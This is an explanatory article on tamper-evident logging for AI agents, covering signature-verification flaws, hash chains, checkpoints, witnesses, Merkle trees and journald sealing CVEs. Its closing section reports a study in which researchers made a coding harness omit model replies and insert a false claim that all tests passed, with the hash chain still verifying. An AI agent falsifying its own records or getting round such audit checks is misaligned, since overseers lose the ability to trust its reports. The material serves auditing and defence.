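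The receipts in Microsoft's lesson store the public key alongside the signature in the signature object, and the lesson's checking code reads the key from there. Suppose an intruder finds a7's record sealed this way.

1. The intruder changes 100 to 900.
2. They generate a new key pair, which takes less than a millisecond.
3. They sign the altered record with the new signing key.
4. They replace the signature and the public key in the signature object with the new ones.

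The lesson's code rebuilds the signing input from the altered record, checks the new signature against the new public key and returns true. Ed25519 is working correctly, because the holder of that key did sign a record of 900. Putting the public key inside the signed payload would not help, because the intruder signs the payload too.

Microsoft's lesson does warn that a receipt shows only that a particular key signed particular content, and that connecting the key to a person or organisation requires separate infrastructure, such as a directory or a registry of public keys. But Microsoft also tells learners that nobody can silently remove a receipt from a chain if the signing key is in a hardware vault and the operator publishes the public key with each receipt. An intruder who can replace the published keys could do so without the key in the vault, by removing a receipt and re-signing all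 the others with their own key. The lesson's code would accept every re-signed receipt.

A developer who reuses the code should pass the function a trusted key as a separate argument and ignore the one in the receipt. A verifier can still compare the embedded key with the trusted key and report a difference.

Farley forbids verifiers from accepting a key embedded in a receipt unless an independent, authenticated source confirms it. A signature that anyone can replace along with its key is, in his words, "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. He added the rule in version 02, after a public stress test showed that version 01 did not rule out embedded keys. The lesson's code seems to date from version 01, so it may predate the rule.

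The draft lets developers keep a temporary option to accept embedded keys while they migrate older systems. The option must be off by default and show a warning when someone turns it on, and the developer must remove it in a later release. Farley also points developers to a set of test receipts with embedded keys in four arrangements, all of which a correct verifier must reject.

### Where the public key should come from

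Farley lists four acceptable sources, in order of preference:

1. A file of keys from a web address that an independent authority ties to the issuer, for example through the website's security certificate.
2. A DID document, which lists the keys for a decentralised identifier and has its own method of verification.
3. A key that the verifier's owner installed in advance.
4. The file `/.well-known/acta-keys.json` on the issuer's website, if the verifier can authenticate the domain.

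Any of these ways of getting the public key will stop a thief who has broken into the storage but doesn't also control the source of the key. The choice matters more when the operator is the suspect, because an operator controls its own website and can replace the key file after a dispute begins. Genuine receipts in the customer's hands would then fail verification, and the operator could call them forgeries. A customer who saved the public key at the start of the contract can still check the receipts, and has even better evidence if the signed contract includes the key. For an audit of the operator, a saved key is therefore better than a fresh download, although Farley ranks the download first.

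Whenever the issuer changes keys, a customer who relies on a saved key has to get the new one through a channel at least as secure as the one used for the first key, because a forger could also announce a "new key".

### A signature made of zeros

Java's ECDSA code omitted the range check in step 6 from version 15 until Oracle fixed it in April 2022. Both numbers in an ECDSA signature, u and v, must be between 1 and N − 1. The verifier, as before, accepts if the x-coordinate of (e/v)G + (u/v)Q is u. Suppose that both numbers are 0:

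1. The verifier should stop here, because nothing can be divided by 0. But software can calculate 1/v as v^(N−2) mod N, which is correct for every permitted v and gives 0 when v is 0.
2. Both multipliers in the formula become 0, so the result is the zero point, whatever the record and the public key.
3. Java's code gave the zero point an x-coordinate of 0. It compared this with u, which was also 0, and accepted the signature.

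JFrog's *CVE-2022-21449 Psychic Signatures* describes the fault as a comparison of 0 with 0. On an affected machine, someone could change 100 to 900 in an agent log sealed by ECDSA, overwrite the signature with 64 zero bytes and pass verification. The forger would not need the signing key, and the forgery would pass even if the auditor had the correct public key from a trusted source.

The usual demonstration of tamper detection would not have revealed the flaw, because the verifier accepted genuine signatures and rejected a record with one changed byte and its old signature. Developers therefore also need to test a verifier with signatures that no honest signer would produce.

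Those tests should include both ends of the range. N leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by N, so a check that rejects only 0 can miss a signature in which both numbers are N. Connect2id's *CVE-2022-21449* describes an incomplete defence in Nimbus JOSE+JWT, a library for signed JSON data. Its conversion code stopped a signature from reaching Java only when both numbers were zero, although people had thought it stopped every dangerous signature.

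The flaw appeared when Java's developers rewrote older C++ code in Java, according to Feisty Duck's *Two Zeros Bypass Java's ECDSA Signature Check*. Neil Madden, a security researcher at the software company ForgeRock, discovered it in November 2021, and Oracle released a fix on 19 April 2022.

Published lists of the affected versions differ. OpenJDK (2022), the project that develops Java's open-source code, lists release families 15, 17 and 18. Oracle's *CVE-2022-21449* (2022) lists only 17.0.2 and 18 among its supported Java SE versions. JFrog also includes Java 16. The official lists probably omit Java 16 because it was out of support. Oracle (2022) explains in its April advisory that it does not test unsupported releases for the flaws it patches.

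Oracle gave the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, counting only its effect on data integrity. Madden writes in his announcement, copied at The Mail Archive, that ForgeRock scored it 10 because its access-management products relied on signatures for so many functions.

The same trick does not work on Ed25519, because its equation does not divide by a number from the signature. Its range check is the test described earlier, that S is less than L.

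### Whose key it is, and when it was valid

Suppose an auditor's key store holds one key for a7's operator and another for a supplier. The supplier writes a false record, names the operator in `issuer_id` and signs with its own key. If `kid` identifies the supplier's key, the equation holds. A program that displays the issuer's name from the payload then attributes the supplier's record to the operator. Farley's rule that `issuer_id` must match `kid` prevents this. The key store should also record which organisation owns each key, because an identifier such as `sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b` does not contain a company's name.

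The last 12 characters of that identifier are the beginning of the public key in Base58, an encoding that uses 58 letters and digits. They are too short to replace the key. There are about 4 × 10^20 possible beginnings for a 32-byte key, and the billion machines from the earlier estimate could try that many keys in about seven minutes. Finding any two keys that share an identifier takes only about 20 billion attempts, which one ordinary computer can make. An operator could then give one key to a customer and the other to an auditor under the same identifier. Two parties who want to confirm they have the same key should compare all 32 bytes.

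Farley recommends that issuers limit the damage from a stolen key by changing keys and publishing the dates between which each one is valid. Suppose a7's key is valid for all of 2026 and an auditor checks the December payment in March 2027. The verifier has to compare the key's dates with the time of signing, because if it used the current date, it would reject every record whose key had been retired. The issuer also has to keep retired keys available.

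These dates do little against someone who steals the key, because the signer writes `issued_at`. A thief who steals the key in January 2027 can sign a record of 900 and date it 1 December 2026, and the record passes because that date falls within the key's valid period. As with a broken algorithm, the auditor needs an independent timestamp, or a copy that someone else stored before the theft, to tell the genuine record from the backdated one.

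A verifier may also need to check a receipt's age. If someone presents a receipt as current permission to act, Farley recommends rejecting it after 24 hours by default. An auditor examining past events should not apply that limit, and the software should only report the receipt's age. The format doesn't require a serial number or one-time value, so the same receipt will pass each time someone presents it within the 24 hours. A system that accepts receipts as permission therefore has to record which ones it has already used.

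### Reporting the result

The sample output for Farley's verifier has four lines marked "ok", which give the signature, the issuer, the decision and the time of issue. The program has checked that the issuer signed the stated time, but not that the time is correct, and a reader could easily take "ok" to mean both. Farley recommends that verifiers also report where they got the public key, but the sample output omits this. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether the verifier used a trusted key or an embedded one.

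"Could not check" should be a separate result from "failed". If the key server is offline or the verifier doesn't support the algorithm, the verifier can't test the signature equation. It must still not treat the record as valid, because a forger could then avoid the check by changing `kid` to an unknown name.

The verifier cannot add its findings to the payload, because any addition changes the signing input. Version 02 of the Acta draft included an optional payload member, `verifier_sigil`, to identify the program that had checked the receipt. Farley specified that the verifier would produce it during the check, but the issuer would already have signed the payload by then, so adding the member would have made the next check fail. Farley has since removed it. A verifier can instead put its findings in a separate report that contains the receipt's digest, and sign the report with its own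 key.

### What a failed check means

A failed check shows that the signature, the public key and the rebuilt signing input are inconsistent under the rules the verifier applied. Any one of them could be wrong, and even if someone edited the record, the failure does not identify who did it.

| Possible cause | Did the recorded facts change? | How an auditor can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the payload | Usually | Compare it with a copy held elsewhere |
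| A disk error damaged the signature | No | Compare it with a copy held elsewhere |
| A database rewrote a date in another form | No | Pass a new receipt through the same database and check it |
| The verifier applied the flat rule to an envelope | No | Apply the envelope rule |
| The issuer signed a SHA-256 digest of the payload | No | Hash the canonical payload and check the signature against the digest |
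| The issuer reused an identifier for a new key | No | Try the key that was valid at the time |

The Acta draft itself has caused failures of this kind. Version 02 defined the signature as covering the canonicalized payload, but another passage used "payload" to mean the whole receipt without its signature. Michael Msebenzi found the contradiction by building his own verifier and recomputing the results from fixed sample data. Farley then examined the software in use and found that both descriptions were accurate, one for envelopes and the other for flat receipts, according to the version 03 change list in his *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026). A developer who followed only one description would have built a verifier that rejected every valid receipt in the other format.

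Msebenzi found two more rules that could make a verifier reject genuine records. Version 02 fixed signature length at 128 hexadecimal digits but also allowed ML-DSA, whose signatures are much longer. It also recommended a limit on a receipt's age without exempting audits, so a verifier that followed the recommendation would have rejected every receipt in an archive from the previous year. Farley corrected both rules in version 03.

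After a failure, an auditor can reasonably try the signature under other known rules. If it passes with the issuer's genuine key, that is strong evidence that the issuer signed this content, because an altered record has only a negligible chance of passing under any of them. If it fails under all of them, the auditor has learned much less, since the issuer may have used a rule that nobody thought to try. Everyday software should apply only the specified rule and leave the alternatives to an investigation. The auditor should also keep the rejected file, because comparing it with another copy may later show what changed.

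A failed check doesn't show whether the signature was faulty from the start or the file changed later. A dishonest operator could therefore send a customer a receipt with a faulty signature, wait for a dispute, and then suggest that the customer damaged or altered the file. Customers can avoid this by checking each receipt when it arrives, while they can still demand a replacement, and by keeping a copy of the file and the public key they used. If a7's receipt passes on 1 December and the stored copy fails in March, the customer can run the same software with the same key on both copies. If the December copy still passes, the failure must be due to a difference in the March file.

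## From one sealed record to a whole log

A signature protects the record it covers and no other. Suppose a7 makes four payments on the morning of 1 December 2026, and the logger signs a separate record of each:

| Record | Time | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | 100 |
| 2 | 09:05 | 250 |
| 3 | 09:10 | 900 |
| 4 | 09:15 | 40 |

If someone with access to the storage deletes the record of the 900 payment, the other three signatures still verify, because none of their signing inputs includes that payment. The signatures also still verify if two lines of the file are swapped. An auditor can restore the order from the timestamps if the signer's clock was right, but the file doesn't record how many payments there were.

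### A chain of four records

In a hash chain, every record after the first contains the digest of the one before it. Acta receipts store this link in the payload as `previousReceiptHash`, so the signature covers it. Farley computes the digest over the whole previous receipt, including its signature. So if an operator re-signs an old payload with a new key, the receipt's digest changes and the next link no longer matches.

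Let h₁ to h₄ be the digests of the four signed records. Record 2 contains h₁, record 3 contains h₂ and record 4 contains h₃. No record contains h₄. A verifier now makes seven checks, on four signatures and three links. Without the signing key, someone who tampers with the file gets these results:

| Change to the file | Signatures that fail | Links that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Change 250 to 25 in record 2 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
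| Swap records 2 and 3 | None | Records 2, 3 and 4 |
| Delete record 1 | None | Record 2 |
| Delete record 3 | None | Record 4 |
| Delete record 4 | None | None |

After the edit to record 2, the link in record 4 still matches because record 3 has not changed. Help Net Security writes that in halo-record, the open-source logger for agents, every hash after an edited record stops matching. That happens when a program recomputes the chain from the edited record onward. A program that compares stored links finds a single mismatch, which shows the auditor where to look.

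The last row of the table shows the serious gap. With record 4 gone, all the remaining signatures and links are valid, and a verifier cannot distinguish the three records from a complete log of three payments. Deleting records 3 and 4 together also goes undetected. Cutting off the end of a log is called truncation. Farley considers it the omission most worth guarding against, because an operator with something to hide usually wants to hide the latest receipt.

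Someone who has the signing key can also rewrite the middle of the log:

1. They change 250 to 25 in record 2 and sign the record again.
2. They compute the new h₂, put it into record 3 and sign that record again.
3. They compute the new h₃, put it into record 4 and sign that record again.

All seven checks now pass. Re-signing takes longer when more records follow the edit, but a computer that makes 20,000 Ed25519 signatures a second can re-sign a million records in under a minute. Rewriting halo-record's unsigned chain requires no key.

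### Checkpoints and witnesses

An auditor needs evidence from outside the rewritten file to detect the change, because nothing inside the file reveals it. A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's length and latest digest, such as "four records, latest digest h₄". If the customer received that statement before the rewrite, an auditor can compute the digest of the fourth record in the operator's file and see that it differs from h₄. The auditor can also use the checkpoint to detect the deletion of record 4, because the file would then have only three records.

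A checkpoint covers only the records that existed when the operator issued it. One issued after record 1 would not expose the change to record 2, and one issued after record 3 would not expose the deletion of record 4. Until the operator issues the next checkpoint, someone can therefore remove or rewrite the records added since the last one unnoticed. A customer's copy of record 4 also serves as a kind of checkpoint, because it contains h₃, which fixes the three records before it.

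A checkpoint stored beside the log is little use, because whoever deletes the records can delete it too. Farley says a checkpoint constrains an issuer only once it has reached a place the issuer cannot later rewrite, and he leaves that place to be chosen for each deployment. Under his rules, a verifier without a checkpoint must not report a set of receipts as complete.

Halo-record sends its checkpoints to a witness, a party outside the operator's control that stores them. According to the project page, the witness receives only the record count and the latest hash, so the contents of the log stay private. Anyone can run a witness, and the page's first example writes the checkpoints to a file on the same machine. That is enough to try the software, but a customer has no reason to trust a witness file that the vendor controls. Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund it by running a hosted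 witness, so he has a financial interest in arguing for independent witnesses.

An operator can also keep two versions of a log and show them to different readers. Suppose the customer's version records a second payment of 250, the auditor's version records 25, and each reader receives a signed checkpoint that matches their version. Every check passes for both readers, and they can discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with different digests for the same log length are evidence against the operator. Farley warns that his format does not require readers to compare what they received.

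A shared witness makes the comparison automatic if it stores one digest for each log length and gives every reader the same list. An operator might still give the witness a four-record checkpoint from one version of the log and a five-record checkpoint from the other. A count and a digest aren't enough to check whether the second log extends the first. But neither version matches both checkpoints, so an auditor will find the conflict by testing a file against the whole list, though they can miss it if they test only the newest checkpoint.

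Farley also describes sending receipts to Rekor, a public log of signed items run by the Sigstore project. A Rekor entry is independent evidence that a receipt existed by a certain time, which makes backdating harder. It does not show how many other receipts the operator issued, so it does not replace a checkpoint.

### Merkle trees

To prove to an outsider that record 1 belongs to a hash chain whose latest digest is known, the operator has to hand over every later record. For a million Acta receipts like the earlier example, each with a link added, that is about 440 megabytes of data, most of it about other people.

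A Merkle tree needs far less. It hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest is left, the root. RFC 6962, the 2013 specification for public logs of website certificates, defines the version that Farley uses for the hidden fields inside a receipt. The same tree works for whole records:

- leaf = SHA-256(00 ‖ record)
- node = SHA-256(01 ‖ left digest ‖ right digest)

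Here 00 and 01 are single bytes in hexadecimal. If the number of leaves is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below that number and the right branch takes the rest. Suppose a7 makes a fifth payment, and the five records have the leaf digests a, b, c, d and e:

```
             root
            /    \
         abcd     e
        /    \
      ab      cd
     /  \    /  \
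    a    b  c    d
```

To prove that record 3 is in this log, the operator gives the verifier the record and the digests d, ab and e.

1. The verifier hashes the record to get c.
2. It hashes c with d to get cd.
3. It hashes ab with cd to get abcd.
4. It hashes abcd with e, and compares the result with the root in a checkpoint.

Changing the amount in record 3 changes c, cd, abcd and the root, unless the forger has found a SHA-256 collision or second preimage. The proof for record 5 is a single digest, abcd. Farley warns that programs written for trees padded to eight leaves would require three digests and reject this correct proof.

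The number of digests needed to check one record grows with the logarithm of the number of records. In a log of a million records, checking one takes at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The verifier can't read the other records from these digests, but if a short record's digest is unsalted, the verifier can guess the record's contents and check whether the guess matches.

The tree also lets a witness check that a log has grown without changes to its earlier records. When the log had four records, its root was abcd. A witness that stored abcd can get the digest e from the operator, hash the two together and compare the result with the new root. A match shows that the five-record log begins with the same four records, even though the witness has seen none of them. Larger logs need more digests for this check, but the number again grows only logarithmically.

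The prefixes 00 and 01 distinguish records from nodes. Without them, ab would be the SHA-256 digest of the 64 bytes a ‖ b. Someone could present those 64 bytes as a record, supply cd and e as its proof, and get the right root. A verifier that expects JSON would reject the record as invalid, but a verifier for binary data might accept it. With the prefixes, a leaf's hash input starts with a different byte from a node's, so presenting one as the other would require a hash collision.

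### A tree that can count its last record twice

Some software handles an awkward number of leaves by repeating the last one. For three records, this gives a tree over a, b, c and c. But a log that really contained c twice would give the same tree:

- root of [a, b, c] = node(node(a, b), node(c, c))
- root of [a, b, c, c] = node(node(a, b), node(c, c))

The root therefore doesn't show whether the log has three records or four. In RFC 6962's tree, the root of [a, b, c] is node(node(a, b), c), which differs from the four-record log's root unless someone finds a hash collision.

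The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* groups events into batches of 100, called epochs, and builds a tree for each, repeating the last leaf as padding. If it repeats the leaf until there are 128 leaves, the next power of two, then 29 different lists, ranging from 100 to 128 entries, have the same root.

An auditor who reads all the records will spot a repeated one because the recorder puts a sequence number and the previous record's digest in each record. A genuine record 101 would have a different number from record 100, and so a different digest. A second copy of record 100 still has the number 100. It also can't correctly follow the first copy, because it would have to contain the first copy's digest, which is the same as its own, and no one can write a record that contains its own digest.

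A verifier that has only a root and one Merkle proof can't be sure from these alone of a record's position. Record 100 has a valid proof at position 100 and another at position 101, so a program that counts proofs by position could count one payment twice. The paper's verification steps don't compare sequence numbers, and neither the root nor the published checkpoint includes the number of leaves. The ambiguity can't be used to hide or alter a record. Adding the leaf count to the data under the root would remove the ambiguity, as would using RFC 6962's tree.

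### The Agent Flight Recorder's results

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built the recorder as a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. For each agent action it stores the call the model proposed, what the guardrails decided, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects, along with the sources, code and other agents involved. It encrypts these details separately and puts their digest into a short record, which it adds to a hash chain. At the end of epoch t, it combines the root of that epoch's tree, M_t, with the previous epoch's result:

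R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

It then publishes the 32 bytes of R_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers store and that its users cannot rewrite unnoticed. The blockchain serves as the witness. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next published value no longer fits the one before it.

An operator can give an auditor the decryption keys for three events in an epoch of 100 without exposing the other 97. But the software derives each event's key from a key for the whole epoch, so a court that obtained the epoch key could read all 100.

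The recorder's speed and storage compare with those of a plain JSON log as follows, for runs of 10,000 synthetic events:

| | Plain JSON log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Time exceeded by 1% of events | 30.7 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The paper describes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as the additions, but those are totals. Either time is tiny compared with a tool call that crosses a network. The 30-millisecond delays occur once per epoch, when the software builds a tree and signs a blockchain transaction, and a production system could do that work in the background. In a replay of 38 events from five runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs, the recorder added about 14 microseconds per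 event.

Publishing one checkpoint per epoch of 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers calculated the lower cost by measuring the computation that each of 100 transactions used on Base Sepolia, a test network, and multiplying it by assumed prices. At one event a second, up to 100 seconds of records would lack a published checkpoint. Cutting the epoch to ten events would reduce that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

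To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at eight positions spread through it and at the last two positions. For the fork attack, they made a separate second version of the log for each position, starting from that position.

| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
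| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Show a forked log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The results match what the design predicts, so they are good evidence that the prototype implements it correctly for these attacks. They are weak evidence about how often the system would catch a real intruder. The chain's 90% rate, for example, depends on the choice of positions. It missed only the final event, which no later record refers to, and if the researchers had picked positions at random it would have missed about one attack in 10,000. (A signature on each event would have caught the edit but not the deletion. The design has none.)

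The perfect score for Merkle trees holds only if the attacker leaves the stored tree alone. An intruder who controls the machine can rewrite an event, rebuild the chain and the trees, and pass every local check. Published checkpoints expose this tampering, as they did the forks, in any epoch whose checkpoint the recorder had already published. The researchers acknowledge that detecting a truncated log after a break-in requires a copy kept elsewhere. They used the SWE-agent runs only to measure speed and storage, so the detection results come entirely from synthetic events. The test also didn't include anyone trying to find a bug in the verifier.

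The paper argues that, of the five arrangements it compares, only a public blockchain works without the parties to a dispute agreeing on a witness beforehand. The verifier must still learn which blockchain program and which account belong to the operator, and the paper suggests that the operator provide this in a signed statement. An operator that could give two customers different statements could again keep two logs, so customers would need to compare their statements or get them from one public place. The paper does not test the recorder against cheaper witnesses such as a timestamp authority.

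Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' cloud accounts, uses a simpler arrangement at large scale. Amazon delivers signed digest files, each containing the hashes of recent log files and a reference to the previous digest file. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares its chain of epochs to these files and points out that the scheme relies on trusting Amazon. That can be an advantage in a dispute between a company that uses CloudTrail and the company's own customer, because the company cannot sign a false digest file in Amazon's name. It would not help in a dispute with Amazon. CloudTrail records the use of Amazon's own services, so a payment that a7 made through another provider would not appear in it.

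### Keys that change as the log grows

Checkpoints protect old records from a stolen key by keeping evidence elsewhere. Bellare and Yee, and Schneier and Kelsey, worked on a different protection in the late 1990s, in which the machine destroys each key soon after using it. In its simplest form, with shared-key tags, it works like this:

1. Before logging starts, the logger and a trusted auditor share a secret key, K₁.
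2. The logger makes the tag for record 1 with K₁, computes K₂ = SHA-256(K₁) and erases K₁.
3. It makes the tag for record 2 with K₂, computes K₃ from K₂ and erases K₂, and so on.

An intruder who takes over the machine after record 3 finds K₄. They can compute every later key from it, so they can write whatever they like from record 4 onward. They would need K₂ to change the 250 in record 2, and computing K₂ from K₄ would mean reversing SHA-256. The auditor has K₁ and can compute all the keys to check the log.

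The protection fails if a copy of an old key survives in a backup or elsewhere in the computer's memory. An operator who saved K₁ at the start can also rewrite the whole log undetected, so a customer who distrusts the operator still needs a witness.

Digital signatures can follow the same principle if the operator creates a new key pair each day, publishes the public key with its date and destroys the signing key at midnight. A thief who broke in on 5 December could not re-sign a7's records of 1 December with that day's key, because its key would be gone. If the thief used the key of 5 December instead, a verifier that checked key dates would reject the records. Publishing key dates, as Farley recommends, therefore protects old records from a later thief only if the operator also destroys the old signing keys.

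Changing keys do not stop truncation by themselves. The intruder who has K₄ can delete records 2 and 3 and switch off the logger, and record 1 still has a valid tag. A running total can prevent this. The logger combines the tags of all records so far with exclusive-or and keeps only the result:

T₃ = t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃

To pass off record 1 as the whole log, the intruder needs T₁, but they can't get it by removing t₂ and t₃ from the total without K₂ and K₃. Swapping two records also changes the total, even though exclusive-or ignores order, because each position in the log has its own key and the swapped records would have different tags.

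The weakness returns if the total is stored carelessly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stores its totals unencrypted beside the log. An intruder can delete the latest entries, restore the total from before they were added, and pass the check. Another system, QuickLog2, avoids this by storing no old totals, but then a failed check shows only that something in the log has changed. The paper's own system, Nitro, saves a total now and then, encrypted with a value that it immediately erases. An auditor can compute the same value from the original secret and find the last saved total that still matches, which shows that the records up to that point are intact.

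### Sealing an operating system's log

Nitro seals the log of an operating system, which can record every request that programs make to open files, start processes or send data. These logs grow much faster than a log of agent actions. In older designs, each event waits in a queue until another program seals it, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough can edit the queue before then.

To close that gap, Nitro computes the tag inside the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, as soon as the event occurs, and replaces the key after every entry. Nitro runs through eBPF, a Linux feature that checks small programs and loads them into a running kernel. Each processor core has its own key and running total, so cores do not wait for one another, and the auditor later merges their logs by timestamp. Like KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, Nitro uses shared keys, so an auditor who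 can check the log could also forge it.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the log each system lost under heavy load. They ran seven stress tests 30 times each on a virtual machine with 36 logical cores. The ranges below run from the easiest test to the hardest for each system.

| System | Seals the log? | Share of log lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.92% to 98.03% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Yes | 9.75% to 52.11% |
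| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.94% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.17% |

QuickLog2 builds on the standard Linux audit program, which discards events when it falls behind. In a test that repeatedly reads and writes data, it lost 98% of the log. A valid seal would show that the remaining 2% was unaltered, but those records would be nearly useless to an investigator. Adding Nitro's tags to eAudit, a fast logger that was not designed for sealing, raised its losses from under 5% to as much as 52%. Nitro's developers conclude that a logger and its seal should be designed together. Their results support this, but they chose the tests and ran them on their own system.

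An agent that calls a tool every few seconds will not overload a logger this way. The measurement matters more to a company that also seals the operating system's log to check what the agent's commands did to the machine.

The researchers also tested Nitro against truncation. They replayed an attack that makes 25 relevant system requests, cut the resulting log at a random point, and repeated this 20 times. Nitro detected the change every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries. For this test, it saved an encrypted total after every entry. It normally saves one only occasionally, so it would still detect the change but locate it less precisely.

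### The flaws in journald's sealing

Many Linux distributions already include a log with changing keys. Journald, the logging part of the system software systemd, has a feature called Forward Secure Sealing, which is meant to protect past entries even if an intruder later takes over the whole machine. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, found several ways around it. Three of them entered the public catalogue of software flaws in 2023, all for version 253 of systemd:

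- An attacker could change past events in a sealed file and then adjust the file so that the integrity check reported no error, according to Debian's *CVE-2023-31439*. The cause was a missing check.
- An attacker could truncate a sealed file and resume sealing, again with no error, according to Launchpad's *CVE 2023-31438*.
- An attacker could change a sealed file so that some views left out messages that were still in it, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. A view that shows only certain services is one example.

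Dörre and Ottenhues trace the flaws to differences between the mathematical model of the sealing method and how journald used it. The usual test, changing one byte and confirming that verification fails, would not have revealed these flaws or Java's ECDSA flaw.

At first the developers reportedly denied that these were security flaws, according to a note in all three catalogue entries, and the catalogue marks the entries as disputed. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-31437* (2023) lists its packages as not affected and gives the dispute as the reason, so that label records the developers' position rather than a test result.

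In a later paper, Dörre and Ottenhues report that the systemd developers nonetheless merged their patches and that journald's sealing is now based on their scheme. *ALT PU 2023 7967 1*, a notice from the distribution ALT Linux, includes a proposed change to systemd among its references for the first flaw. But Debian lists systemd packages up to version 262 as vulnerable to that flaw, which conflicts with the paper's account. Dörre and Ottenhues know the code best, and Debian may not have updated its list.

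An administrator who relies on journald's seal should therefore test the installed version, and can start with the code the researchers published with their first paper. Sending regular checkpoints to another machine that the logged machine cannot freely write to is also worthwhile, because the patch the researchers originally suggested for truncation was only a partial fix.

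## What a valid seal does not show about an agent's actions

Signatures, hash links and checkpoints show whether a log has changed since someone wrote it. An auditor looking into an AI agent's conduct usually wants to know other things, such as whether a7 really paid 100 and whether it made other payments that morning. The harness determines what goes in the log before it signs anything, so a log can pass every check even if it records a payment that never happened and omits others that did.

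### Five claims about one payment

Suppose a7's record of 100 verifies, and the auditor got the operator's real public key from a trusted source. That result supports some claims about the payment and leaves others open:

| Claim | Does the valid seal support it? | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The signed bytes are unchanged | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| The operator's key signed them | Yes | Nothing more needed |
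| Agent a7 made the payment | No | A payment credential that only a7 can use |
| The payment was 100, at 09:00 | No | The bank's record of the payment |
| The log contains every payment | No | A list of payments that the harness did not write |

Integrity means that recorded entries are unchanged, while completeness means that every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) includes "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make. A signature helps support the claim that the logs are tamper-proof, but not the claim that they are complete.

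A valid seal does not show that a7 made the payment, because the harness wrote the text `"agent":"a7"` in the record. If one harness runs ten agents and signs all their records with one key, a reader cannot tell from the signature which agent acted. Farley's access decision receipts have no required field for the agent, and their `issuer_id` identifies the signer. Giving each agent its own key would narrow the possibilities, but any person or program with access to a7's key could still sign in a7's name.

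### A genuine signature on a false entry

Suppose a7 pays 900 but the harness records the payment as 100. The harness signs the false record, and the signature verifies because the calculation does not depend on what happened at the bank. Cryptographers would not call this a forgery, because the holder of the key signed the message.

Anyone who can use the key can sign a false record, including an intruder on the machine or an agent that can run commands there. False records can also be signed without any dishonesty. If a payment tool converts currencies and the harness logs the amount before conversion, every record will have a valid signature, but many will show the wrong amount.

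Adding supporting details to the record doesn't help if the same signer writes them. Farley's format has an optional `evidence` field, where an issuer can state that another organisation, such as a fund administrator, confirmed some fact behind a decision. The issuer could simply invent the confirmation. Farley therefore tells auditors to count it as independent only if all of these hold:

1. The entry contains the other organisation's own signature.
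2. The auditor gets that organisation's public key from outside the receipt, and the key matches the identifier in the entry.
3. The auditor has grounds to believe that the receipt's signer does not control that key.
4. The signature verifies over the stated fact.

Without the third condition, an issuer could create a second key, name it after the administrator and use it to confirm its own claims. Even a genuine confirmation covers only the stated fact and is not tied to this receipt. An issuer could attach the same confirmation to many decisions, so the auditor also has to judge whether the confirmation is relevant and recent enough.

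### Permission to pay and payment

The `"decision":"allow"` in a7's Acta receipt records only the result of a policy check. The tool could have crashed after that check, or the bank could have refused the transfer. Farley forbids verifiers from treating an "allow" receipt as evidence that the tool ran, and warns that people often make this mistake.

A missing execution receipt does not prove that a payment never happened, because some systems issue receipts only for decisions. Farley says that to record what happened, the issuer needs to sign a second receipt after the tool returns and link it to the decision.

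The second receipt is better evidence, but it still contains only what the harness observed. If the connection drops after the bank takes the money but before its reply arrives, a harness that falsifies nothing may still record the payment as failed. The auditor would need the bank's record to find out that it went through.

### Making a harness write falsehoods

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, began by examining the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for programming, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing close. The other three kept a log that the software only adds to, and one of those also stored a checksum of its log.

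A language model read each framework's code three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no qualifying record. The human check was weaker. Two people re-judged 33 of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just below the 80% that the researchers had set in advance. The audit leaves out frameworks without public source code. It would not have counted a log that only the harness signs, so it is evidence that independent records are missing, not a survey of which frameworks use signatures.

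Dai and colleagues made a harness, the open-source coding assistant aider, write false records. They added a hash chain over its record and changed how it saved the model's replies. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model never produced. When the researchers recomputed the hash chain, it verified on all 28 runs.

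This outcome was certain from the design, because the chain hashes whatever the harness writes. The researchers tested a hash chain and not a signature, but a signature by the same harness would have passed too. For every byte string m, true or false, a working signature scheme gives

Verify(public key, m, Sign(signing key, m)) = accept

A signature prevents people who lack the key from altering the record undetected, but in this test the record already contained false information when the harness sealed it.

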